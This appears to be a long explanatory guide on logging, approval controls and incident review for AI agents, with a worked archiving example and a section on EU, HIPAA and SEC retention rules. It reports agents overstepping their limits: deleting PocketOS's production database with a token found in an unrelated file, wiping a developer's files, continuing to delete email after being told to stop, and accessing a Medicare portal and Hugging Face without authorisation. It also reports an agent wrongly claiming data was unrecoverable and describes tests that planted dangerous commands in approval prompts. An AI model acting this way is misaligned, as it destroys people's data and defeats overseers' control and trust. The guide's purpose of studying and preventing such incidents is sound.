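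A limit on denials is an easy safeguard to add. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, returns to manual approval after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. A limit of twenty would have stopped the archiving job before it finished, and someone would probably have noticed the legal holds, but the limit would not have caught the 180 extras.

Reversal counts can also mislead. The count may rise because staff have become better at spotting mistakes, and it may be zero because the log lacks the previous values needed to reverse anything.

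### What approval rates do and don't prove

According to Anthropic, users of its coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that they approve carelessly. The rate would be the same if 3% of requests were unwise and users rejected exactly those, or if they rejected 3% of requests at random.

A high approval rate can simply mean that most requests are harmless. OpenAI measured an automated reviewer on real requests from Codex to act outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it normally works. The reviewer approved 99.1% of them, and fatigue can't explain that rate because the reviewer is software. Because ordinary use contains few dangerous requests, OpenAI judged the reviewer's safety on constructed cases instead.

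Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check in Claude Code blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these figures to justify making its own check the default. The testers also had no data of their own at risk, and employees might be more careful with their company's customers. But the fall during long sessions fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

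The type of request also seems to matter. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Approving a bulk action is more like approving a plan, so managers may review a list of 4,000 accounts more carefully than users review individual permission requests. But people also reject plans because they want the work done differently, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch dangers.

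In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 participants without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions. Participants who decided on every action allowed 94% of the necessary ones and 40% of the excessive ones. They could partly tell the two apart, but not reliably enough for their approval to be the only protection.

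Another group in the study first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They mostly chose "ask", and then approved 67% of the excessive requests that reached them. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that ran in this group, and an audit trail would show all 133 as approved and successful. Yan assigned some members of this group after the random assignment had ended, so the comparison between groups is weaker evidence than the counts within each group.

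An approval rate also doesn't show which requests were approved without anyone seeing them. New users of Claude Code approve all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the actions ran on automatic approval. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Companies should count automatic approvals separately, or their approval rates will look like evidence of human review.

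Few rejections may also mean that people supervise in another way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. A log of interruptions would therefore help reviewers judge the approvals. It also refers to work at Google DeepMind in which researchers expect attackers to cause approval fatigue deliberately, so an unusual number of requests shortly before a harmful one is worth investigating.

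*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), lists evidence that could show whether approval is more than a formality, including how long approvers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether the screen shows the affected records and the consequences. Someone should also check the quality of a sample of reviews. If approval is only a formality, Hsu and colleagues would treat the agent as more autonomous than the company's policy states.

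The draft also recommends testing approvers with proposals that contain a material error, and having software block those proposals before they take effect. For the archiving job, the company could add a few obviously active customers to a preview. Even if a manager rejected all 20 such previews, their long-run miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

### Harmful actions that succeed

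The main limit of failure rates is that a harmful action that succeeds lowers them. If the archiving agent had also archived 1,000 active customers, its failure rate would have dropped from 4.0% to 3.2%. An agent deleted the production database at PocketOS, a software company, and that deletion would also count as a success.

In a larger example from Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes on about two thousand pods (small groups of programs that run together) during a long internal session. It also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran. Without it, the log might have shown two thousand successful actions and no failures.

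Manual approval doesn't remove the problem. Anthropic also used a model to grade sessions that its safety software had already flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Because these percentages cover only flagged sessions, they don't show how common such harm is in ordinary use.

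Where an approved list exists, comparing every successful action with it catches all the unapproved ones, as it did with the 171 accounts. For the other 3,800, the comparison shows only that the manager approved them. Some of those customers may pay every month without ever logging in, which would make them active by any sensible definition. The comparison can't identify these customers, so a person has to examine some of the successful actions.

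### How many successes to check

In auditing, the deviation rate is the share of cases in which a control didn't work as prescribed. The tolerable rate is the highest deviation rate an auditor would accept without changing the planned reliance on the control. The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, suggests a tolerable rate of 5% or less if the auditor relies mainly on the sample, and 10% or more if other evidence supports the control.

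The standard gives the example of a sample of 60 with a tolerable deviation rate of 5%. If the auditor finds no deviations, the risk that the true rate exceeds 5% may be acceptably low. If the auditor finds two or more, the risk may be too high. The arithmetic supports the first conclusion, since finding no deviations in 60 cases puts the upper limit on the true rate at about 4.9% with 95% confidence.

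A reviewer who checked a random sample of 60 of the 4,180 accounts against the approved list would find at least one of the 180 extras about 93% of the time. Comparing the whole lists finds all 180 with very little effort, so sampling makes little sense here.

The example also shows that a tolerable rate from accounting can be too high for customer accounts. The agent locked out 171 extra customers without approval, but they make up 4.3% of the target set, so an auditor who knew the exact figure could still call it tolerable under a 5% limit. The company should set the tolerable rate according to the harm, and for accounts under legal hold it should probably be zero.

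Before drawing a sample, the reviewer has to decide what counts as one case. Approval happens once per job, so 60 accounts from a single job provide very little evidence of whether the approval step usually works. To test that, the reviewer needs 60 jobs from the whole period and should check whether each job's target set stayed within its approved list. Under PCAOB standards, an auditor would ordinarily count a missing approval record as a deviation.

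Random samples often miss rare mistakes. If 5 of the 3,971 successes were serious errors, a sample of 60 would have about a 7% chance of including one. The reviewer would have to check about 1,800 accounts to raise that to 95%. It's more efficient to search for signs of trouble, such as a payment in the past month or an open order, check every account that has one, and take a random sample of the rest.

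Auditors cannot find actions missing from the agent's log by sampling that log. The PCAOB tells them to sample from a source that would include the missing items, which here means the database's own log.

A reviewer who finds a deviation should ask why it happened. PCAOB distinguishes honest errors from deliberate irregularities, and notes that a deviation doesn't always cause a misstatement. For example, a job that ran without approval may have archived the right accounts. The missing approval still matters because the next job may archive the wrong ones.

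### Planned tests with harmless items

A planned test shows whether a control works before a real job depends on it. Auditors call a similar procedure re-performance. PCAOB ranks it above inspecting documents, watching staff at work and asking them questions, and doesn't accept questions alone as sufficient evidence. The company in the example could run these tests:

| Control | Planned test | Result if it works |
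|---|---|---|
| Legal-hold rule | Try to archive a held test account with each credential | The database refuses every attempt |
| Approval tied to a list | Approve ten test accounts and add an eleventh before the start | The job stops or leaves out the eleventh |
| Check of unconfirmed results | Drop the response after archiving a test account | The software looks up and records the new status |
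| Manager's review | Put active test customers in a preview | The manager rejects the preview |

The first three controls run in software, which behaves the same way each time if nobody changes it. A few tests are enough, but the company should repeat them whenever it changes the model, a tool, a credential or a rule. The manager's attention varies from day to day, so the control that relies on the manager needs many tests. The PCAOB also wants auditors to vary their tests from year to year so nobody can predict them.

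The tests should run on the live system, because a control can be in the policy document but missing from the running configuration. The agent and the approver should not see the label that keeps test items out of the failure rate, because they might behave differently if they recognised a test. A passed test shows only that the control worked in that case, so a refusal for svc-archive doesn't show that the control would work for svc-billing.

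### Ranking weaknesses by possible harm

The missing link between the approval and the list doesn't appear among the failures, so a team that works through the failures by frequency would never find it. That team would start with the legal-hold denials, which make up 96 of the 167 unsuccessful accounts.

The PCAOB ranks a deficiency by whether it could reasonably lead to a misstatement and how large that misstatement could be, regardless of whether one has occurred. Ranking the archiving job's deficiencies the same way, with harm to customers and records in place of misstatements, gives a very different order.

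| Weakness | Accounts affected | What could happen next time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing ties the approval to a list | 180 | An agent archives or deletes any number of records that nobody approved |
| The legal-hold rule may not cover every credential | At least 1 | The company alters evidence that it must preserve |
| The software doesn't look up unconfirmed results | 30 | Customers lose access without anyone knowing, or an agent pays a refund twice |
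| The target list is stale | 41, plus any silent mistakes | Customers who have just returned lose access |
| The selection step ignores legal holds | 96 | Very little, as long as the rule blocks every attempt |

The first weakness ranks highest because the harm it could cause has no limit. The same approval step might also apply to delete_volume, where one extra item could be the production database.

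Ranking the selection step last depends on the legal-hold rule, which acts as a compensating control. The PCAOB credits such a control only if it is precise enough to catch the harm in question. If the test shows that svc-billing can archive accounts under legal hold, the two weaknesses together could destroy evidence, and both repairs become urgent. That is a good reason to run the test first, although the suspicion rests on only one account.

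### When a low failure rate becomes a target

Suppose the company tells the team that runs the agent to get the failure rate below 2%. The team could change the job in several ways:

| Change | New failure rate | Effect on customers and records |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel the 41 errors as skipped | 3.0% | None, but nobody investigates the errors |
| Count the 30 unknown accounts as succeeded | 3.3% | Nobody looks up whether they are archived |
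| Let the agent archive accounts under legal hold | 1.7% | The company alters 96 records that it must preserve |
| Leave held accounts out of the selection | 1.7% | The agent no longer tries to archive them |

The last two changes meet the target with the same rounded figure, although one removes a working control and the other repairs a weak one. The first three changes together would reduce the rate to zero, but the 171 unapproved accounts would still exist and be counted as successes.

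People loosen permissions to avoid interruptions, even when they have no target for reducing denials. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow practically any command. Pressure to reduce denials would give employees another reason to write such rules.

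The company would be safer without a target for denials. It could instead set a target for the share of unknown outcomes that staff resolve within a day, or for the share of bulk jobs that software compares with an approved list. Teams can distort these figures too, but doing so is less likely to give an agent more power.

The log should record every change to permissions and to the rules that sort error codes into outcome classes. When a sorting rule changes, the analyst can use the original error codes to calculate one month's failure rate under both the old and the new version. The team responsible for the failure rate shouldn't be able to change permissions or sorting rules without approval from someone outside the team.

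## Reconstructing an incident from the logs

An incident review has to stop the damage, establish what the agent did and undo it where possible. Taking one of these steps too early can spoil the evidence needed for a later one. For example, if staff reset all the accounts in the archiving job before checking them, the accounts themselves would no longer show which of the 30 unknown ones the agent had archived.

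| Step | Record it needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent and revoke its credentials | Running jobs, with the receiving system's own job numbers, and every credential the agent could reach | Work continues in another system or through a forgotten token |
| Preserve the logs | Where each log is, who controls it and when it expires | Evidence disappears on its normal schedule |
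| Fix the list of affected items | Stored target list, item records, the target system's change log | Staff restore too little, or overwrite records the agent never touched |
| Build one timeline | Entries from at least two independent systems, linked by the job identifier | The first person to tell the story decides what happened |
| Separate the cause from the missing controls | The instruction, the session log, and the permissions and rules in force that day | The company blames the model and leaves the permission in place |
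| Restore | Previous values or a backup, and the time the job started | Staff guess what the records used to contain |
| Verify the restore | A separate record of what should exist | Customers discover the gaps |
| Notify | Which people the affected items belong to, and what the agent saw or changed | The notice is late, wrong or sent to the wrong people |

### Stopping the agent and preserving the logs

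Telling an agent to stop may not work. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, gave an agent access to her email. It began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages and continued after she told it to stop, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. Revoking the agent's credentials and ending its process don't depend on the model following instructions.

Ending the agent's process may not stop the work. Salesforce and Amazon S3 can keep running a bulk job after the agent that submitted it has stopped, so someone has to cancel the job in that system, using the job ID it assigned. If the agent was making the calls itself in a loop, ending its process stops the work, but the outcome of any call still in progress is unknown.

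Staff should revoke every credential the agent could have reached, including tokens in files on the same machine. They should first save a copy of each credential's permissions, because some systems stop displaying them once a token is revoked.

Evidence on the agent's own machine is the most likely to disappear first. If the agent runs in a temporary container, its session log and any scripts it wrote may be lost when the container closes. It is therefore best to cut the network connection and revoke the credentials, then copy the files before shutting the machine down. Investigators should question the agent only after they have copied the session log and removed the agent's tools, because the questions would add new text to the evidence and an agent that still has its tools may try to repair the damage.

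Investigators need to pause automatic deletion of logs in other systems. OpenAI told the Australian government about an agent's access to a government portal 83 days after it happened. If the portal had kept its logs for only 60 days, staff would have had no logs of the access to compare with OpenAI's account.

### Finding every affected item

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his working files in 103 seconds. He later removed the post, and the press reports, including TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, appear to be based on it alone. Volny.centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* attributes the timing to logs he published.

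The developer had asked for eleven repairs to software that analyses stock options, and ten went smoothly. For the last one, the agent had to rebuild a test copy of the project, and it wrote a script to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another folder. The script followed the junctions into the live project and removed 55,550 files in total. A dry run, which lists the files without deleting them, would have listed far more than 7,332.

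The deletion also destroyed most of the evidence needed to repair the damage. Git, which tracked the project's history, had stored it in the same folder. Only Git's index survived, with 7,221 file paths and none of the files' contents. The developer couldn't restore anything from this partial list. He would have needed item records and a backup on another machine.

The list of items affected by the archiving job starts with the 3,993 newly archived accounts in the database's change log. These do not include account 27504, which was archived under the billing agent's credential hours after the job ended. A reviewer should therefore search for later changes to every item in the target set, under any credential.

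Other software may also have reacted to the archiving. For example, a billing system might have stopped invoicing those customers, and reopening their accounts might not restart the invoices. If the systems passed the job identifier along, the reviewer can find these effects with one search. Otherwise, someone has to list each system that reads account status and check it separately.

### Two accounts of the PocketOS deletion

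PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. On Friday 24 April 2026, it lost its production database. The founder described what happened in a post on X (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

According to Crane, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging (test) environment when it found a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway. It found a Railway token in a file unrelated to its task and used it to send a single deletion request. The volume held the production database. Crane wrote that the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups.

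Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS had meanwhile restored a three-month-old backup, and he spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway then recovered the database. Its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the customer has all its data back. This account matches Crane's on the command and on how the agent obtained the token, but differs on other points.

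| Question | Crane | Abdelwahab, for Railway | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the token have had fewer rights? | No, every token could do everything | Yes, narrower tokens existed, but this one covered the whole account | The token's creation record and Railway's permission rules on that date |
| Did the backups survive? | No, they were on the deleted volume | They only looked unavailable, and Railway also kept offsite copies for disasters | The storage system's deletion log and a trial restore |
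| Did PocketOS lose data? | Three months of it, when he wrote | No, Railway recovered it | A comparison with payment records |

Crane wrote before the recovery, so he may have correctly described what he could see at the time. He and Abdelwahab are partly discussing different limits on tokens. Abdelwahab lists tokens for an account, a workspace or a project, which restrict where a token works. Crane also wanted limits on what a token may do. He had created this token to manage web domains. Even a token restricted to the production environment might have been able to delete the production volume.

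Press reports introduced further discrepancies. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage, whereas Crane described more than 30 hours without an answer about recovery. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* says that the agent was allowed production-level access but doesn't explain how it got the token. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, repeats the outage claim and reports "significant data loss" without mentioning the recovery. A reviewer should therefore name the source of every timeline entry and note whether that source observed the event directly or repeated someone else's description.

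#### What the logs could show

Crane and Abdelwahab both published the deletion command but no log entries. Outsiders therefore can't verify the nine-second figure or tell whether it covers only the request or also the steps before it.

Railway's log could show when the request arrived, which token it used and which volume it named, but probably not that an agent had sent it. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's API handled the request as it would have one from a command-line tool or an automated deployment script. Only a log of the session could show the agent searching the files, finding the token and composing the command. A reviewer could match the two logs by the volume's identifier and the time.

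The clocks on two systems rarely agree exactly. If Railway's clock had been a minute slow, the deletion would have had an earlier timestamp than the agent's command. A reviewer should convert all times to UTC, keep the original times next to them, and use the order of request and response to estimate how far apart the clocks are.

A record of the token's earlier use would also have helped. If the token had only ever been used to change domain settings, the first request to delete a volume was clearly outside its purpose, and Railway or a gateway could have refused the request.

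### Why an agent's account of its own error is not a log

Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion and published its answer as a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking, had run a destructive action nobody asked for, and hadn't read Railway's documentation.

A reviewer could check some of this in a session log, which would show whether anyone had asked for a deletion and whether the agent had opened the documentation. But the agent also wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and a reviewer can't confirm that from the log unless the model wrote the assumption down before acting. The model generated its explanation afterwards, in reply to a question from an angry founder and with the result already in its context. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* likewise advised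 readers to be cautious about details that came from the chatbot.

The agent also claimed in its confession to have violated every principle it was given, but the rule it quoted about destructive actions covers "git commands", and deleting a cloud volume isn't one. A company that accepted the confession without reading the rule would conclude that the agent had broken a clear rule, and would miss that the rule didn't cover the deletion.

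A model's statements about recovery need just as much checking. Landymore mentions in Futurism that a Replit coding agent deleted a business's database in the summer of 2025. The agent reportedly told the owner, wrongly, that the data couldn't be restored. An owner who believes such a claim may give up or let the remaining copies expire. An agent may also wrongly say that a backup exists, and nobody may check until they need it.

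Self-reports are still useful as alarms. In the case of the 48,000 files, Claude Code addressed the developer by name and told him to stop and read its message because it had broken something. That was probably the fastest way for him to find out. But reviewers should count the lost files by comparing the disk with a backup, and they should label the agent's explanation as a statement made after the event.

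### Separating the cause from the missing controls

The immediate cause of the PocketOS deletion was the agent's decision to delete a volume. If the review had stopped there, the company might have switched models and left the same token in the same file. For each control, a reviewer should ask whether it alone would have prevented the deletion or made it easy to undo.

The token is the first possible cause. Crane wrote that he would never have stored it in that file if he had known it could delete volumes, and that Railway's token page gave no warning. Abdelwahab accepts that the page didn't make the right choice obvious. If the token had worked only for domain settings, Railway would have refused the deletion and the log would show a single denied request.

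A delay would have allowed the deletion but made it easy to reverse. Railway already gave people who deleted a volume in its dashboard 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API were immediate and permanent. Railway staff knew about this difference because another customer had lost a volume through the API on 13 April, eleven days earlier. A Railway employee explained the difference to that customer in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*.

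Railway now applies its 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API and also delays deleting the backups. Crane noticed the problem within minutes, so that change alone would have spared his customers most of the trouble.

The written rule could not have blocked the request, however it was worded, because a model can fail to follow its instructions. Crane draws the same conclusion and wants the provider to enforce such limits in its API and tokens. He also proposes a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as one sent by text message.

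If an agent deletes something on a Friday afternoon, a 48-hour undo window closes on Sunday afternoon, possibly before anyone is back at work. The window may also cover only one kind of deletion. In another forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data inside a database asked Railway for the same recovery as PocketOS. The reply was that the cases were very different, because the PocketOS agent had deleted the whole volume and Railway keeps a snapshot for that. An agent that deletes 4,180 customer records usually does so inside a database, where such a snapshot may not exist.

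### Restoring the data and checking the result

The simplest way to restore a damaged system is to copy an entire backup over it, but this erases everything people have done since the backup. PocketOS faced a version of this problem because its customers had resumed work on a three-month-old copy, and the recovered database would lack whatever they had entered in that copy.

Point-in-time recovery avoids some of the loss. According to Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, it creates a second database alongside the one in use, with the data as it was at a chosen moment. For the archiving job, staff could choose the moment just before the start time in the job record, then copy back only the status of the affected accounts. If the item records contain the previous values, as they should, staff can copy the statuses from there and don't need the second database. The restore is also a bulk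 action, so it needs its own job identifier, approval and item records.

When no backup exists, session logs can sometimes help recover lost files. In August 2026, Claude deleted a developer's home directory while testing a script meant to delete files safely. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that he recovered most of his data from session logs, Git and other sources. A session log may contain the text of files the agent read or wrote, but not of files it never opened.

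Railway's guide warns that a backup nobody has ever restored is unverified. A restore needs checking too. This query compares each account's current status with its status before the archiving job. It assumes the live data is in a table called `customers`.

```sql
SELECT i.previous_value AS should_be,
       c.status         AS is_now,
       count(*)         AS accounts
FROM final_items f
JOIN items i
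  ON i.job_id = f.job_id AND i.item_id = f.item_id AND i.attempt = 1
LEFT JOIN customers c ON c.account_id = f.item_id
WHERE f.job_id = 'job-7f3a'
  AND f.outcome IN ('succeeded', 'unknown')
GROUP BY i.previous_value, c.status;
```

| should_be | is_now | accounts |
|---|---|---|
| active | active | 3868 |
| on_hold | on_hold | 130 |
| on_hold | active | 3 |

The total is 4,001, so no account is missing. A check that only counted archived accounts would have found none and passed the restore. The last row shows three accounts that should be on hold for unpaid bills and are now active. The restore may have lifted those holds by mistake, or the customers may have paid since. The payment records can show which happened.

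This query can't find accounts that the agent's own item records omit, but a second source can. After PocketOS restored its old backup, its newest customers were missing from the database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Crane saw this as a problem that would take weeks to clean up. Stripe's records also provided an independent list of the missing customers, which someone could have used to check the later recovery.

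### How long detection and notice take

Crane could raise the alarm within ten minutes because a deleted database is hard to miss. Unauthorised reading can go unnoticed for months, since the data stays in place.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent in internal training and evaluation opened non-public files while researching medical spending. The files were on a portal with statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, runs the portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

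| Event | Date in Canberra | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gains access to the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has documented the incident | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| Agency staff read the email | 11 September | 84 |
| They confirm the vulnerability | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office learns of it | 19 September | 92 |
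| The government announces it | 24 September | 97 |

Some accounts date the access to 18 June because it was still that evening in UTC. The time difference may also explain why Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) says that OpenAI detected the problem on 11 August. Combining a UTC date for the access with a Canberra date for the email overstates the delay by a day.

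For most of the first 54 days, OpenAI seems to have had the evidence but not looked at it. According to its statement, much of which appears in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), it began to review earlier activity only after the Hugging Face incident in July. The review covered billions of training and evaluation runs. Without those records, OpenAI might never have found the access, but a routine search for unexpected connections could have found it in June.

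Better logs would not have shortened the next 29 days, because OpenAI already knew. The email then sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox for public tips, which staff check once a day. OpenAI has since apologised for its response (*How we will do better for Australia*, 2026). A company that runs agents should find out in advance whom to call at each organisation whose systems the agents use.

The portal's owner didn't detect the access either. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the investigation would examine why. He also said the agent had been refused several times before it gained access. If the portal logged those refusals, an alert for refused requests followed by a success might have caught the access the day it happened.

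The Hugging Face incident shows that investigators can detect an intrusion before they know who was behind it. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 covers an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face's logs could show what the intruders did on the platform, but linking them to OpenAI's agents probably required searching OpenAI's records too.

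OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that this monitoring allowed the company to notify the state of New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours, Infobae reports. It isn't clear whether the 48 hours began with the access or with the alarm. The UK's AI Security Institute reportedly contained an incident within an hour, but containment time is measured only until the agent stops, so it can't be compared with how long a victim waits for notice. A company should record the times of the event, detection, attribution, containment and notice separately.

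Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts after the Hugging Face incident and found no similar cases on Australian sites. This is useful evidence, but the review could find only cases that the transcripts recorded and the search could detect.

In its first notice of an incident, a company should state which logs it searched, because its findings may change. OpenAI told Services Australia by email that it had no evidence the model had accessed credentials, but in a statement later that month it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency that relied on the email might have left working passwords unchanged for more than two weeks. Until a company has finished checking, it is safer to tell the recipient to replace any credentials the agent could have reached.

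## Retention, legal duties and reporting to overseers

As the Medicare case showed, a company can investigate an old incident only if it still has the logs. Few laws set a minimum period for keeping such logs, and those that do mostly cover one industry or one kind of AI system.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. The logs must help people notice when a system becomes risky or changes substantially. They must also help the provider (the organisation that develops or sells the system) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it) monitor the system. A company that builds an agent for its own use is usually both provider and deployer.

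Article 12 lists exact log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who checked the result. Providers of other high-risk systems have to work out which events matter. The Article doesn't mention logging each affected record separately or protecting logs against later changes. A provider could therefore claim that one entry is enough for a job that alters 4,180 records, and a regulator could answer that this gives too little traceability for the system's purpose. The Commission's planned guidelines on compliance may resolve this question.

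The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the same minimum for providers. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so six months will sometimes be too short. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change the required period. Financial institutions subject to EU governance rules keep these logs with the documents financial law already requires.

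A retention setting of 180 days falls just short of the six-month minimum, because six calendar months last 181 to 184 days. GitHub's search for agent events and Purview's records from non-Microsoft applications both have this 180-day limit. A company that relied on either for a high-risk system would have to export the logs before they expired.

None of these duties applies yet. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start for many high-risk systems, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets the start at 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. A system already in use by its starting date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by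 2 August 2030 in any case. The amended Article doesn't define a significant change, so a company that later gives its agent a new model can't be sure of keeping the exemption.

#### Why most enterprise agents are not high-risk

The high-risk category is limited to systems that pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. A system can also be high-risk because its intended use falls within a listed field. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples.

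An agent that archives inactive customer accounts, sorts invoices or updates a product catalogue would normally fall outside both groups. Under the Omnibus, AI used solely for the non-safety aspects of automation or convenience isn't a safety component.

But an ordinary agent can become high-risk because of how someone sells or uses it. Under the draft guidelines, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its instructions and sales material present it as fit for almost anything and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing suggests otherwise.

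A company that gives a general agent a high-risk task, such as rejecting job applicants in bulk, may also take on the provider's duties, including those in Article 12. Under the Omnibus, the original vendor doesn't have to help if it clearly ruled out high-risk use. The company might then have to produce logs that the vendor never designed the agent to write.

The European Commission notes that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

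### Health data and financial controls

The security rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, binds health plans, most healthcare providers and the companies that handle patient data for them. Section 164.312(b) requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems with electronic patient data, and section 164.308 requires regular reviews of records such as audit logs. Neither section mentions AI agents, lists the fields to record or sets a retention period for logs. Section 164.316 sets a six-year period for written policies and for the actions and assessments that the rule requires organisations to document. People often cite this period for logs too, but whether it covers raw logs is open to argument. A hospital would be safest keeping at least its job records and the results of its log reviews for six years.

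The Securities Exchange Act requires companies listed on US stock exchanges to keep accurate books in reasonable detail, and to have controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions have management's authorisation. Management reports each year on whether the company's internal control over financial reporting works. Item 308 of Regulation S-K, issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission, requires the company to keep "evidential matter, including documentation" that reasonably supports this assessment. Item 308 doesn't prescribe logs or a retention period, and the seven-year rule for audit papers binds the external auditor, not the company. An agent's archiving of customer accounts matters here only if it affects figures such as revenue. Issuing 4,000 refunds clearly matters, and an approval record tied to the list of refunds would be good evidence.

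### Standards and guidance

Technical standards may fill some of the gaps in Article 12. In June, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI logging, had reached its final draft and that a related European standard had gone out for comment, so neither was finished. DIN, the German standards body, already lists ISO/IEC 24970 with the year 2026 in *Artificial intelligence*.

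The European standard should matter more for compliance. Once the EU recognises a standard as harmonised, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, the project record from the European standards bodies, lists the standard as not yet harmonised. It gives a planned publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the first AI Act deadline. Late standards were one reason for the Omnibus delay, so companies shouldn't rely on that date.

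VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), from a German engineering association, summarises the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 as it stood in December 2025. Under the draft, systems would log normal operation, automated checks and human interventions. For errors, they would record the code, the failed operation, any retries, and the steps taken to escalate and recover. These details fit item records well, but the draft sets no fixed format, so two companies could both follow it and still keep logs that an auditor can't query the same way.

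NIST's work on agents is at an earlier stage. Booth and colleagues asked for comments on logging in a draft paper but set no requirements. NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, already covers the content, protection and review of audit records for US federal agencies, but each organisation sets its own retention period.

The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), is guidance with no legal force, but it is more specific about agents than the AI Act or HIPAA. Under the heading of auditability, they ask for the following:

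| Who | What the report asks for |
|---|---|
| Agent developers | Logs of inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected, and a screen where users can inspect what the agent did for them |
| Deployers | Logging that suits the agent's task, protection of the logs, tamper evidence, and alerts that support incident response |
| Whoever runs the software that coordinates several agents | One coherent trail across agents and organisations |

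Bengio and colleagues conclude that regulators and standards bodies are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. Article 12 requires automatic recording but doesn't mention tamper evidence, so the claim is a better description of where policy is heading than of current EU law.

The requested records of reasoning and rejected plans would help investigators, but they would also add a lot of free text to the log. Free text is the hardest kind of record to keep safely for long.

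### How long to keep each record

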